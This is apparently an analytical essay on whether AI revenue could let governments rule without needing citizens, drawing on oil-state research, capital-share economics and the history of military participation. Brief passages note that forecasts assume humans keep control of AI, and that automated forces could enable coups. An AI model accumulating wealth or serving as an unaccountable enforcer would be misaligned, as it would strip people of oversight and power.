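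Scholars also mean different things by a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, distinguish the claim that oil prolongs autocracies from the claim that it makes politics more stable in general. The leading American AI companies operate in a democracy, and evidence that oil helps dictators survive gives little reason to think that AI revenue would create new dictators. If oil money tends to preserve whatever political system is already in place, AI money might even help preserve democracy.

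Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, directly examined whether a country's starting point matters. They compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of other countries that had a similar earlier record of democracy and similar other characteristics. The comparison covered the period after the peak of oil discoveries, when new finds start to become rarer. The study's main test therefore concerns a later stage, when rulers may try to keep rivals away from the remaining oil, although Drago and Laine cite it for what happens once a country discovers oil.

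On average, the countries' level of democracy was 8 per cent lower than that of their artificial twins. Gabon avoided a decline because political reform followed its peak. India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Their results fit the view that existing democracies are safer, but two countries are a very small sample. India also imports most of its oil, and its government has never been able to live on oil revenue, so its experience can't show what would happen to a democracy whose government could.

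People can also become better off while they lose political power. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) examined major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not been resource-rich. Income per head rose and stayed higher, education improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. Drago and Laine rely on an older literature in which resources make most people poorer. Smith's result is closer to the bottom tier described at the start, whose members may live comfortably but have no say.

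### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two rulers can use similar resource wealth. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 in resource rents per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would govern them for decades came to power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Equatorial Guinea's president and his small circle kept the oil wealth, and most people remained in abject poverty. The comparison is a little unfair because the country's oil boom began only in the 1990s, but the gap is still very large.

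In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) used British diplomatic records to work out why Oman's government became generous. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country first earned money from oil in the 1960s, had refused to share it. His 1968 budget allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

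A left-wing revolt began anyway in 1965 in Dhofar, Oman's southern region, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to liberate the whole country. In 1970 a second movement began attacks in northern Oman. That July, Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British backing. Both Qaboos and the British believed that only rapid development could prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70 per cent in 1972. The number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent more on the army, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

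Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman and his son Qaboos both had oil money and did not need taxpayers. Said behaved much as the intelligence curse would predict, but Qaboos did the opposite because he feared being overthrown.

Oman is only one case, and British advisers had unusual influence there, so Eibl and Hertog also looked for the pattern worldwide from 1950 onwards. They compared oil-rich countries that faced a serious mass movement against the regime with similar countries that did not. Over the 15 years after such a movement appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and access to health care and education became more equal. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own state. Threats also didn't consistently improve welfare in countries without oil, where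 governments found it harder to pay for both schools and soldiers.

The effect appeared with left-wing movements but not with religious or fascist ones, though there were few of those. Repression also increased after threats of every kind. Oil-rich rulers seem to have used welfare and force together, as Qaboos did. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that poor public services may help cause revolts. They argue that this would, if anything, make their estimate too low, because services in such countries would have been getting worse before the revolt.

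These results support the view in the previous section that fear can lead rulers to redistribute even when they don't need people's work. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has to give up power because nobody trusts its promises, whereas oil rulers provided schools and clinics and kept power. Oman's government has kept its promise, providing generous services for decades after the revolt ended.

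Eibl and Hertog's explanation for this is that welfare is hard to withdraw once people have it, because opponents can rally people against the cuts. Drago and Laine doubt that the arrangement would last under AI. A regime that buys off its people can always return to repression, and they expect surveillance and cheap drones to let it find and defeat almost any rebels. If they are right about the drones, the regime could also cut welfare without fearing the opposition this would provoke.

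### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed both democratic and fair. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the country's finance ministry, is cautious about recommending it as a model. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had an efficient civil service with little corruption, a working legal system, and newspapers that kept watch on the government. Drago and Laine conclude that few states could do what Norway did, and that doing so is getting harder, since freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

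This is a good reason not to expect Congo to turn into Norway, but a weaker reason for pessimism about AI, because many of the countries likely to earn large AI revenues have long-established elections and courts. Norway may well be a better comparison for them than Congo. Ross likewise saw no sign that large oil discoveries had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

However, Norway is a milder test than it looks. About 70 per cent of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the government has never been able to do without its people's work. In 1995 fuel exports were 13 per cent of Norway's economy, compared with 46 per cent of Kuwait's. At Norway's level, Ross's equation implies a loss of about a third of a point on a ten-point democracy scale, which would be hard to notice in any country. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can handle a large windfall,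 but no such democracy has yet had one so large that the government no longer needed taxpayers.

### How AI differs from oil

People seem to regain some bargaining power as their country's oil runs out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production began to fall. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points compared with the general trend, and by about 20 points in the larger producers. It is harder to argue that oil countries are undemocratic for unrelated reasons when these countries changed as their own oil declined. The result is compatible with Masi and Ricciuti's findings, because discoveries usually peak long before production does, while oil money is still coming in.

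A government that lived on AI revenue might never face a decline like the end of the oil age. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries partly because that age will end, and it has begun to reform its treatment of women at the same time. A state funded by AI would have less reason to prepare for a decline, particularly if the technology kept improving. This difference strengthens the argument, but less than it might seem, because AI revenue could fall sharply without AI running out. Chips become obsolete within a few years, and competition between suppliers can destroy profits even while output grows.

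The prospect that AI could do the state's own work strengthens the argument far more. An oil government doesn't need taxpayers, but it still depends on clerks, doctors and soldiers. It has to hire them from its own population or from abroad, and they may steal from it or change sides. Eibl and Hertog mention defections from the security forces as one of the risks that make repression unattractive. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might get his revenue, administration and police from the same machines. No oil state has been in that position, so the history of oil probably understates the danger.

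Oil also leaves the rest of the population employable. The oil industry needs few workers, but an Omani can still earn a living as an electrician, and a government that runs short of oil money can start taxing electricians. This is why Drago and Laine count a more varied economy as one of the two main ways out of the resource curse, along with good government. Under full automation, a more varied economy would not be a way out, because machines would also do the work in any new industry.

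Oil and AI also differ in who buys them, which weakens the argument. Kuwait sells its oil to foreigners, so its government gets paid whether or not Kuwaitis are prosperous. AI companies sell much of what they produce at home, often to businesses that sell to households, so a government that let most of its people become poor would lose some of its revenue. Drago and Laine, like Jain, think the economy could eventually manage without ordinary consumers. Until then, an AI state would have a financial reason to care about its people's income that Kuwait has never had. The comparison with oil works better for a small country that hosts data centres and exports nearly all their output.

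Unlike an oilfield, an AI industry can also bargain with the government. Before they had oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had to take account of the merchants' wishes because they depended partly on them. Oil money made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. If AI taxes came from a few private companies, the government would again depend on a small group of wealthy taxpayers, who could threaten to invest elsewhere. By the logic of rentier theory, these companies would gain a say in government because they funded it. Most citizens would be no better off, but the result would be closer to an oligarchy than to Saudi Arabia. A government could avoid this dependence by nationalising the companies, but it would then be much closer to the oil states of the 1970s.

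Finally, most of today's oil states began to collect large rents before they had established parties, independent courts or a free press. Many countries would already have these institutions when AI revenue arrived, and the United States and much of Europe have had them for generations. The experience of Norway, India and Colombia suggests that having these institutions first matters, although all three governments continued to depend on their people. The best time to decide who controls AI revenue may therefore be while workers still pay most of the taxes, as they did when Norway made its rules for oil.

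## Who receives the income when machines replace labour

A government can live on AI revenue only if a large share of national income goes to whoever owns the machines. At present most national income goes to workers. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put wages at about 60 per cent of the economy and said the figure had held for hundreds of years. Imas added that the share has been so steady that some economists suspect an accounting error. The second step in the argument, in which wages shrink and the money goes to AI's owners, would break a pattern that lasted through the introduction of steam power, electricity and computers.

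### When more machines make their owners richer

When owners buy more machines, each machine earns less, because people put machines to their best uses first. Whether the owners' share of total income still rises depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises capital's share of income. Below 1 they are called gross complements, and accumulating capital lowers that share.

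Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a standard production function in which the elasticity is the same however much capital there is. A simple rule follows from it. Let s be the capital share at the start, s′ the share afterwards, k the factor by which capital per worker grows, and σ the elasticity. Then:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so that owners receive 50p for every £1 of wages, and capital per worker grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the 50p becomes 5p and the capital share falls to about 5 per cent. At an elasticity of 2 the exponent is one half, so the 50p becomes £1.58 and the share rises to about 61 per cent.

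The table uses the same production function to show output, wages and owners' income as multiples of their starting levels. The number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Total wages | Owners' income | Output lost if everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 62% |
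| Perfect substitutes | 83% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 17% |

Wages don't fall in any row of the table. At an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income falls from 67 to 39 per cent, but their wages rise by 72 per cent because the extra machines make them more productive. A falling labour share is therefore compatible with rising wages.

The last column is more relevant to the political argument because it measures the loss workers could threaten. At an elasticity of 1 or below, an economy without workers produces nothing. At 2, a general strike would still reduce output by 62 per cent, although wages make up only 39 per cent of income. The labour share therefore understates workers' power to disrupt the economy unless machines can replace them almost perfectly.

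### Piketty's theory and the robots

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Incomes then become ever more unequal only if capital keeps its share of income as it accumulates, so his argument required an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), an essay, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

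The case that machines could not easily replace workers in the past is strong. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent while the amount of capital has grown enormously, which would be an odd coincidence if machines could easily replace workers. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found low substitutability to be a robust result, at least for the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. If machines could already multiply without workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

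Piketty's main evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarcer yet its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after leaving out housing and properly accounting for depreciation and prices.

None of these estimates covers a machine that can do everything a worker does. An extra tool adds little without a worker to use it, but a machine like this could operate without one. Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to rise towards 100 per cent once labour is no longer a bottleneck. The machines could be expensive at first. Trammell and Korinek point out that a machine costing ten times a worker's wage becomes worth building once wages have risen tenfold, so ordinary growth would eventually lead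 to full automation wherever it is technically possible.

Incomes would then depend on who owns capital, and ownership is far more unequal than pay. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and that of wealth at 0.75 (corrected from 0.83 in January 2026). For shares in public companies they estimate well over 0.9, since the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

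If all wealth earned the same return, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75, above the highest recorded for any country (0.63, in South Africa in 2014). Trammell and Patel expect even more inequality, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to make chips, robots or energy. These figures leave out taxes and benefits, which could make the incomes people live on much more equal.

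The gap would keep widening if some people saved more or earned better returns. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 and 8 per cent a year, the first is about six times as large after a century. At present a family that falls behind can save part of its wages. Under full automation it would have no wages to save, and Trammell and Patel think that heirs who spent the family fortune would almost never recover it. Wealth would then come mainly from inheritance, and inequality would be much closer to the fixed ranks of neo-feudalism than it is today.

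### Which owners would gain

Trammell and Patel worry that ordinary savers cannot buy into the companies that grow fastest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. These firms increasingly own secret technology that small investors can't assess, which gives the firms less reason to sell shares to the public. By the June 2026 interview Trammell was less concerned. He noted that, excluding the tiniest companies, private firms still make up well under 20 per cent of total market value, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares before long.

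The companies that build AI may not be the main beneficiaries. Most of the wealth that railways created went to people who shipped goods on them. Imas contrasts electricity, where users received most of the benefit, with social media, where the platforms kept it. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, as Imas thinks possible, competition would hold down the developers' profits and AI would resemble electricity. The gains would then reach anyone with shares in ordinary companies, though 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

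For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods quickly made their underused workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end, leaving each country's relative income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

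In the interview, Trammell suggests that such countries buy shares in the AI supply chain now, through a national fund or subsidies to their citizens, because even small savings could grow very large. This advice suits countries with savings better than countries in debt.

### Work that nobody would miss

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes wages after AGI in more detail. Its model assumes that computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy and machinery. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy production and logistics, is work without which growth would stall. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level while everything else expands. In the model, computers eventually do some of every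 kind of bottleneck work, but people may still do all of some supplementary work.

In this model, a worker's wage depends on what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Suppose the computing needed to replace an hour of a translator's work costs $30. No employer will pay the translator more than $30 an hour, but competition between employers should push the wage up to that level, because hiring the translator frees computing power for other uses. A potter whose work nobody automates earns less than the computing would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

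The labour share then falls simply because computing power grows while the population does not. If the world's computers can do as much work as all its people, labour receives half of all income. If they can do nine times as much, labour receives 10 per cent, and if they can do 99 times as much, it receives 1 per cent. In the long run, labour's total pay is the same in all three cases.

Machines could take a while to replace labour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together performed about 10^21 in 2023. On those figures, the computers matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, in a world of eight billion people. This may greatly overstate the gap, because a program can do a job with far less computing than a brain uses, but the less computing a job takes, the lower the ceiling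 on its wage.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. If they did, some could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so competitive markets would have to pay them at least as much to stay. This argument applies to the total wage bill, not each person's pay, and it assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. People in the zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo answers that wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs, added together, would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

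Trammell and Korinek describe another way wages could fall. Investors can put money into robots that work alone or into equipment that people use. As robots improve, more of the money goes into robots and workers have less equipment. In their example, equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, and wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' efficiency. In this model, wages could therefore fall while the economy boomed, but they would not have to.

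In Restrepo's model, whether the change is gradual depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, workers move from one task to another as machines take over, and total wages keep rising. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, pay can drop suddenly when someone works it out, while workers whose tasks are hard to automate would earn large premiums. The second case is more likely to produce the sudden losses that, in Ova's account, make people willing to revolt.

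Restrepo's title refers to how AGI would change what work means to people: if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI it would not. Workers in this model could be better paid than they are now and still have no political bargaining power, because with computers doing 99 times as much as people, a worldwide general strike would cut output by only 1 per cent.

### Why labour might keep a larger share

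Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make machines easier to substitute for workers and that the capital share may rise as a result, but he disputes that this implies a share of 100 per cent. Unless machines replace workers perfectly, the share can approach that level only if capital grows without limit. People keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for saving. Advanced chips may lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, mostly because better ones appear. If savers want another 3 per cent, the next machine must earn 33 per cent a year, no matter how many there are already. Once new machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 per cent.

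A return of 33 per cent means that a machine pays for itself in about three years. Few investments today do that reliably, but a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year easily would. Obsolescence also slows growth less than wear and tear does. A chip loses value because next year's chip does more for the same money, so the world's computing power can keep growing even if spending on chips does not.

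Albrecht is more convincing about the decades before any such endpoint, when labour would still matter. He argues that a tax on capital would then hurt workers by leaving them with fewer machines to use. But the rentier-state argument doesn't depend on capital receiving all income, because a government could probably do without workers' taxes if capital's share were 80 per cent.

Another reply is that people will keep paying for human company and human work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent did two centuries later, and that the rest found jobs nobody had imagined, including his own as a podcaster. Thompson thinks listeners want a person, mistakes included. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, where work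 is valued partly because a human does it. It could include a doctor who leaves the diagnosis and paperwork to AI but still tells the patient the result.

Imas presents experimental evidence that buyers offer much more for a one-off art print when they believe a person, rather than an AI, made it. When buyers heard that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print did not change. This suggests that people were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production destroys. Imas admits that nobody has the data to say how many jobs offer buyers this kind of connection.

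Even a mild taste for human work could in theory be enough to keep most spending going to labour. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. People who already have plenty of machine-made goods get almost nothing from more of them, so the price of these goods collapses, while a human service such as a concert is worth as much as ever. With one unit of human services per person, labour's share of spending rises from 9 per cent when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person to 52 per cent when there are five and 99 per cent when there are ten.

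Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero eventually. Inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers, but singers still receive a negligible share of spending. All the arts, entertainment and recreation in the United States make up 1.1 per cent of the economy. Some people will also never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life or an advantage in war. Human concerts also take up time that people could spend on something machines do far better.

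In the June interview, he called the effect of full automation on the capital share ambiguous. The outcome depends on whether inventors keep finding new uses for machines faster than people tire of the old ones. They have so far, which favours Trammell's prediction over Thompson's, but only if we assume the pattern will continue.

If Thompson were right, workers would keep their income and the state could still tax wages. But workers might lose some of their power, because singers and baristas can't shut down the electricity supply by going on strike. Trammell notes that a few star performers might also take most of the money, leaving the typical worker with very little.

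### What the forecast takes for granted

Trammell and Patel ask what follows if Piketty's theory comes true, and much of the criticism concerns what that question leaves out. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises. But he lists premises they never state: that humans survive and prosper, that they still own most capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it when machines far outthink them, and that somebody enforces their property claims however large these become.

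Mowshowitz considers these assumptions much less likely than the ones the essay discusses. If AI systems make the best investments and may own property, they would end up with nearly all the wealth without stealing any. If they may not own property, their human owners still have to control them. Trammell and Patel's forecast and predictions of a rentier state or private lordships therefore apply only if people first solve the problem of controlling AI. Thompson also finds it odd that such capable machines would remain under human control and the property law of 2025, and he expects ideas about property to change as abundance grows.

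The two critics are also less troubled by inequality itself than Trammell and Patel are. Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if everybody had everything they wanted. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people own galaxies, and he argues that a very small tax in such an economy could keep everyone in comfort. But he worries that great wealth turns into power.

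### Households that leave the market

So far the owners still sell things, so a government can at least see their income. Carvalho describes a further step in which they stop selling. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The state collects corporate tax on the profit, income and payroll taxes on wages, and consumption tax on the shopping. In Carvalho's scenario, the family converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and cotton on its own land and do the housework. Nobody buys or sells anything, so these taxes raise nothing. Measured output also falls, although the family lives as well as before.

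Carvalho's scenario answers the objection that owners need customers more completely than Jain's claim that the rich could do most of the spending, because a household that makes what it uses does not need customers. But it also undermines the third step of the argument, since a rentier state needs large AI profits to tax and self-supplying households would not report any. The scenario is therefore more likely to lead to a bankrupt government surrounded by private estates than to a rich despotism. For the same reason, a ruler who wanted to live on AI revenue would have a strong interest in stopping wealthy families from leaving the market.

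Complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely. Making advanced chips currently takes memory from South Korea, factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and no family could reproduce all of that on its estate. Carvalho says only that rich households could partly supply themselves, and suggests they might instead form a club that trades critical resources among its members. Tax collectors could look for those trades. The families would also still own land and factories, which a government can tax without waiting for a sale, provided it can make the owners pay.

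The people outside would be in something like Restrepo's zone without AI. They could still work for each other, so losing rich customers would not by itself ruin them. They would suffer more from losing the factories and land that the rich kept for themselves. Former car workers can make cars for their neighbours only if somebody still has a car factory, and the family's robots may now be growing cotton on the fields that used to feed the town.

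## What changes when soldiers and police can be machines

The fourth step in the argument is that machines could do the work of guards, police officers and soldiers. A family that feeds and clothes itself with robots still needs to keep its former workers off the land. Until now that has meant hiring people who are often no richer than the crowd they face. The argument depends heavily on this step, because in the earlier example of a revolt, only automated force made the workers harmless.

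### Why orders need people

A ruler can survive one officer's refusal to act against protesters, but not a refusal that spreads through the army. On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar of the time, soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. The next morning, one of the regiments that had fired mutinied. Most of the garrison joined within days, and the tsar abdicated before the week was out. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He lost his command and went to prison, and other officers carried out the order.

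Rulers have long tried to keep sympathy from restraining their police. One method, according to the 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control. The essay predicts that autonomous weapons will offer the same advantage on a much larger scale. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay from 2023, argues that revolts would become pointless because a robot army would never hesitate to shoot.

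A plot to seize power is also harder to keep secret when it needs many people. If each person has a one in ten chance of reporting it, a plot that needs twenty people stays secret about 12 per cent of the time, and one that needs three stays secret 73 per cent of the time. A commenter on the 2023 essay points out that an AI army doesn't inform on its owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated forces could make coups more likely, whether the plotters hold office, work for the companies that build the machines or serve a foreign enemy.

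Another commenter is less worried. Today, the American armed forces could ignore the voters and take what they want only if a great many soldiers went along, and the commenter thinks a country could replace this unwritten check with formal ones. Machines that obeyed only the lawful chain of command might even prevent the usual kind of coup, in which soldiers follow their officers against the government. But somebody would have to verify whose orders the machines accept, which the commenter expects to be much harder than checking a physical weapon.

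### Knights, guns and democracy

The idea that weapons shape governments is much older than AI. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that takes part in its wars. He argued that the gap between the top and bottom of society tends to be small where rulers need many fighters and large where a few well-equipped fighters are enough. As Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) explains, he regarded economic power as secondary and thought the only irreducible kind of power was "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence".

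Andreski also expected power to concentrate when attack is easier than defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that a drone swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to stop, which by his rule would favour concentration. In Ukraine, however, cheap drones have also helped a smaller army hold off a larger one. Andreski's own forecast is another reason for caution. In 1954 he thought that better transport and the growing advantage of organised forces over unarmed people would make it fairly easy to hold down the world's population. But over the next twenty years, European empires lost most of their colonies to peoples they heavily outgunned.

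Medieval cavalry is the classic case of a low participation ratio. In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup, which reached western Europe by the eighth century, created the feudal aristocracy. Stirrups let a rider charge with a lance without falling off. Armoured horsemen then became the decisive force, but each needed horses, equipment and years of training. Frankish rulers supported them by granting land in return for mounted service, and the men who held the land became a ruling class.

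Few historians now accept such a simple causal chain. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that the stirrup made new methods possible but not inevitable. Armoured cavalry had fought without stirrups since the third century BC, and Frankish soldiers on foot sometimes beat mounted knights. The military historian Stephen Morillo argues that part of the causation runs the other way. Good infantry needs a central government to drill it, whereas landed families can train their own sons to ride, so cavalry tends to dominate where the state is already weak. Something similar may apply to robots, because governments choose which weapons to buy, and a government that fears its people has a particular reason to buy weapons that don't depend on them.

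*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that guns brought back the advantage of numbers, so a lord in his castle could no longer count on defeating a peasant revolt, and governments had to win over the people who carried the rifles. According to the essay, the next generation of weapons will depend on information and on mass-produced smart machines such as drones, which a state may be able to make however unpopular it is. Such a state could easily ignore mass protests, although a lone hacker or saboteur could still do a lot of damage. The essay also mentions two explanations of democracy's success that have little to do with weapons: democracies can raise more tax, and they can change rulers without a civil war.

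Its readers quickly found a problem with the dates. Longbows, pikes and guns had begun to threaten mounted knights by about 1200 and had clearly overtaken them by about 1500, but most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Carvalho also mentions the samurai, superb swordsmen whose social position collapsed once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. The delay was shorter in Japan, which introduced universal conscription in 1873 and gave all adult men the vote in 1925.

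Athens is an equally awkward case for the theory. One reader attributes its democracy to the heavy infantry, who were prosperous enough to demand a say, and another to the skilled, mostly poorer men who rowed its warships. That both accounts fit is a reason to distrust the theory, because almost any successful army contains some group that later looks indispensable. Sparta had the most feared heavy infantry in Greece and was not a democracy. Even in Athens, only 10 to 20 per cent of residents were citizens.

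### Railways and the mass army

The dates fit better if the important invention was the railway. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to get most of its food from the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry both the men and their food. The averages below cover only years in which a great power was at war.

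| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and his co-authors then compared each country with itself before and after three dates. After 1859, when France first used railways for war on a large scale, forces were about two million larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles were becoming available, that share fell back to roughly its pre-1859 level. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms, made no detectable difference across the great powers.

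Countries with more railway track mobilised more people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The railway pattern could arise because governments preparing for war built more track, but other research suggests they mostly took over existing lines. The evidence on missiles is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

Truly universal conscription also came late. Napoleon let the rich pay for substitutes, and some groups in France could still avoid service until 1905. Austria introduced universal conscription in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. These dates are much closer to the spread of the vote than the arrival of guns was, and they fit the association between war and voting rights described earlier. But Russia had no parliament until three decades after it introduced universal conscription. China has had universal conscription since 1953 without competitive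 elections, although the peasants who fought for Mao Zedong in the 1940s did get land reform.

Military service can therefore bring people rewards without giving them a say in government. The scholar Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn service into rights and other rewards "convertibility", and argues that it varies with how militarised a society is. Black Americans had little of this ability. Hundreds of thousands served in each world war, yet most Black Southerners could not vote until 1965.

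The period since 1970 is the hardest for the participation theory to explain. Britain had already ended conscription, and the United States followed in 1973. Armies shrank, so by Andreski's logic ordinary people should have lost power. But dozens of countries became democracies over the next 25 years, and no established democracy took the vote away from people because it no longer needed them as soldiers.

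Voting rights may have survived the decline of the mass army because even a small army consists of people. A government that needs 100,000 volunteers rather than three million conscripts has less reason to please the whole population, but its soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd. If their ability to refuse matters more than their number, we can infer little about robots from the decline of the mass army, because robots would remove that ability as well. Another possible explanation is that voting rights have become hard to withdraw, in which case robots would matter less. The record since 1970 fits both explanations.

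Foreign mercenaries are the nearest historical equivalent of a robot army, since they have few ties to the people they might have to shoot. About half the soldiers of the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic were foreigners, according to Onorato et al. The republic did not become a military despotism, perhaps because its merchants paid for the troops and kept control of the money. Rulers who replace local soldiers with machines may likewise still depend on local taxpayers.

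### Facial recognition in China

The good evidence on automated force is about surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems and what happened to unrest afterwards. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records by prefecture, an administrative area between a province and a county.

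Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, AI contracts rose the next quarter by 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Places heading for unrest might have been buying more AI anyway, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on what police buy. They used an algorithm to pick out the local weather conditions that best predicted unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The unrest predicted this way was followed by a larger rise in AI purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

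They tested whether the systems worked by looking at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. It did so less where the police already had more AI, and each additional standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought AI together with high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that the result doesn't merely reflect efficient local government.

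This is a careful study, but its results are more modest than some summaries suggest. The AI mainly dampened flare-ups and made almost no difference when the weather was average, though Carvalho cites the study as evidence that the purchases succeed in quelling unrest. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. If surveillance also reduced the chance of a successful revolt by a quarter, from 80 to 60 per cent, the owners in the earlier example would still have to transfer 93 to the workers, instead of 129. Beraja and colleagues deny that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

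The systems saved some labour. A year after buying them, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Departments still need officers to arrest the protesters that cameras identify.

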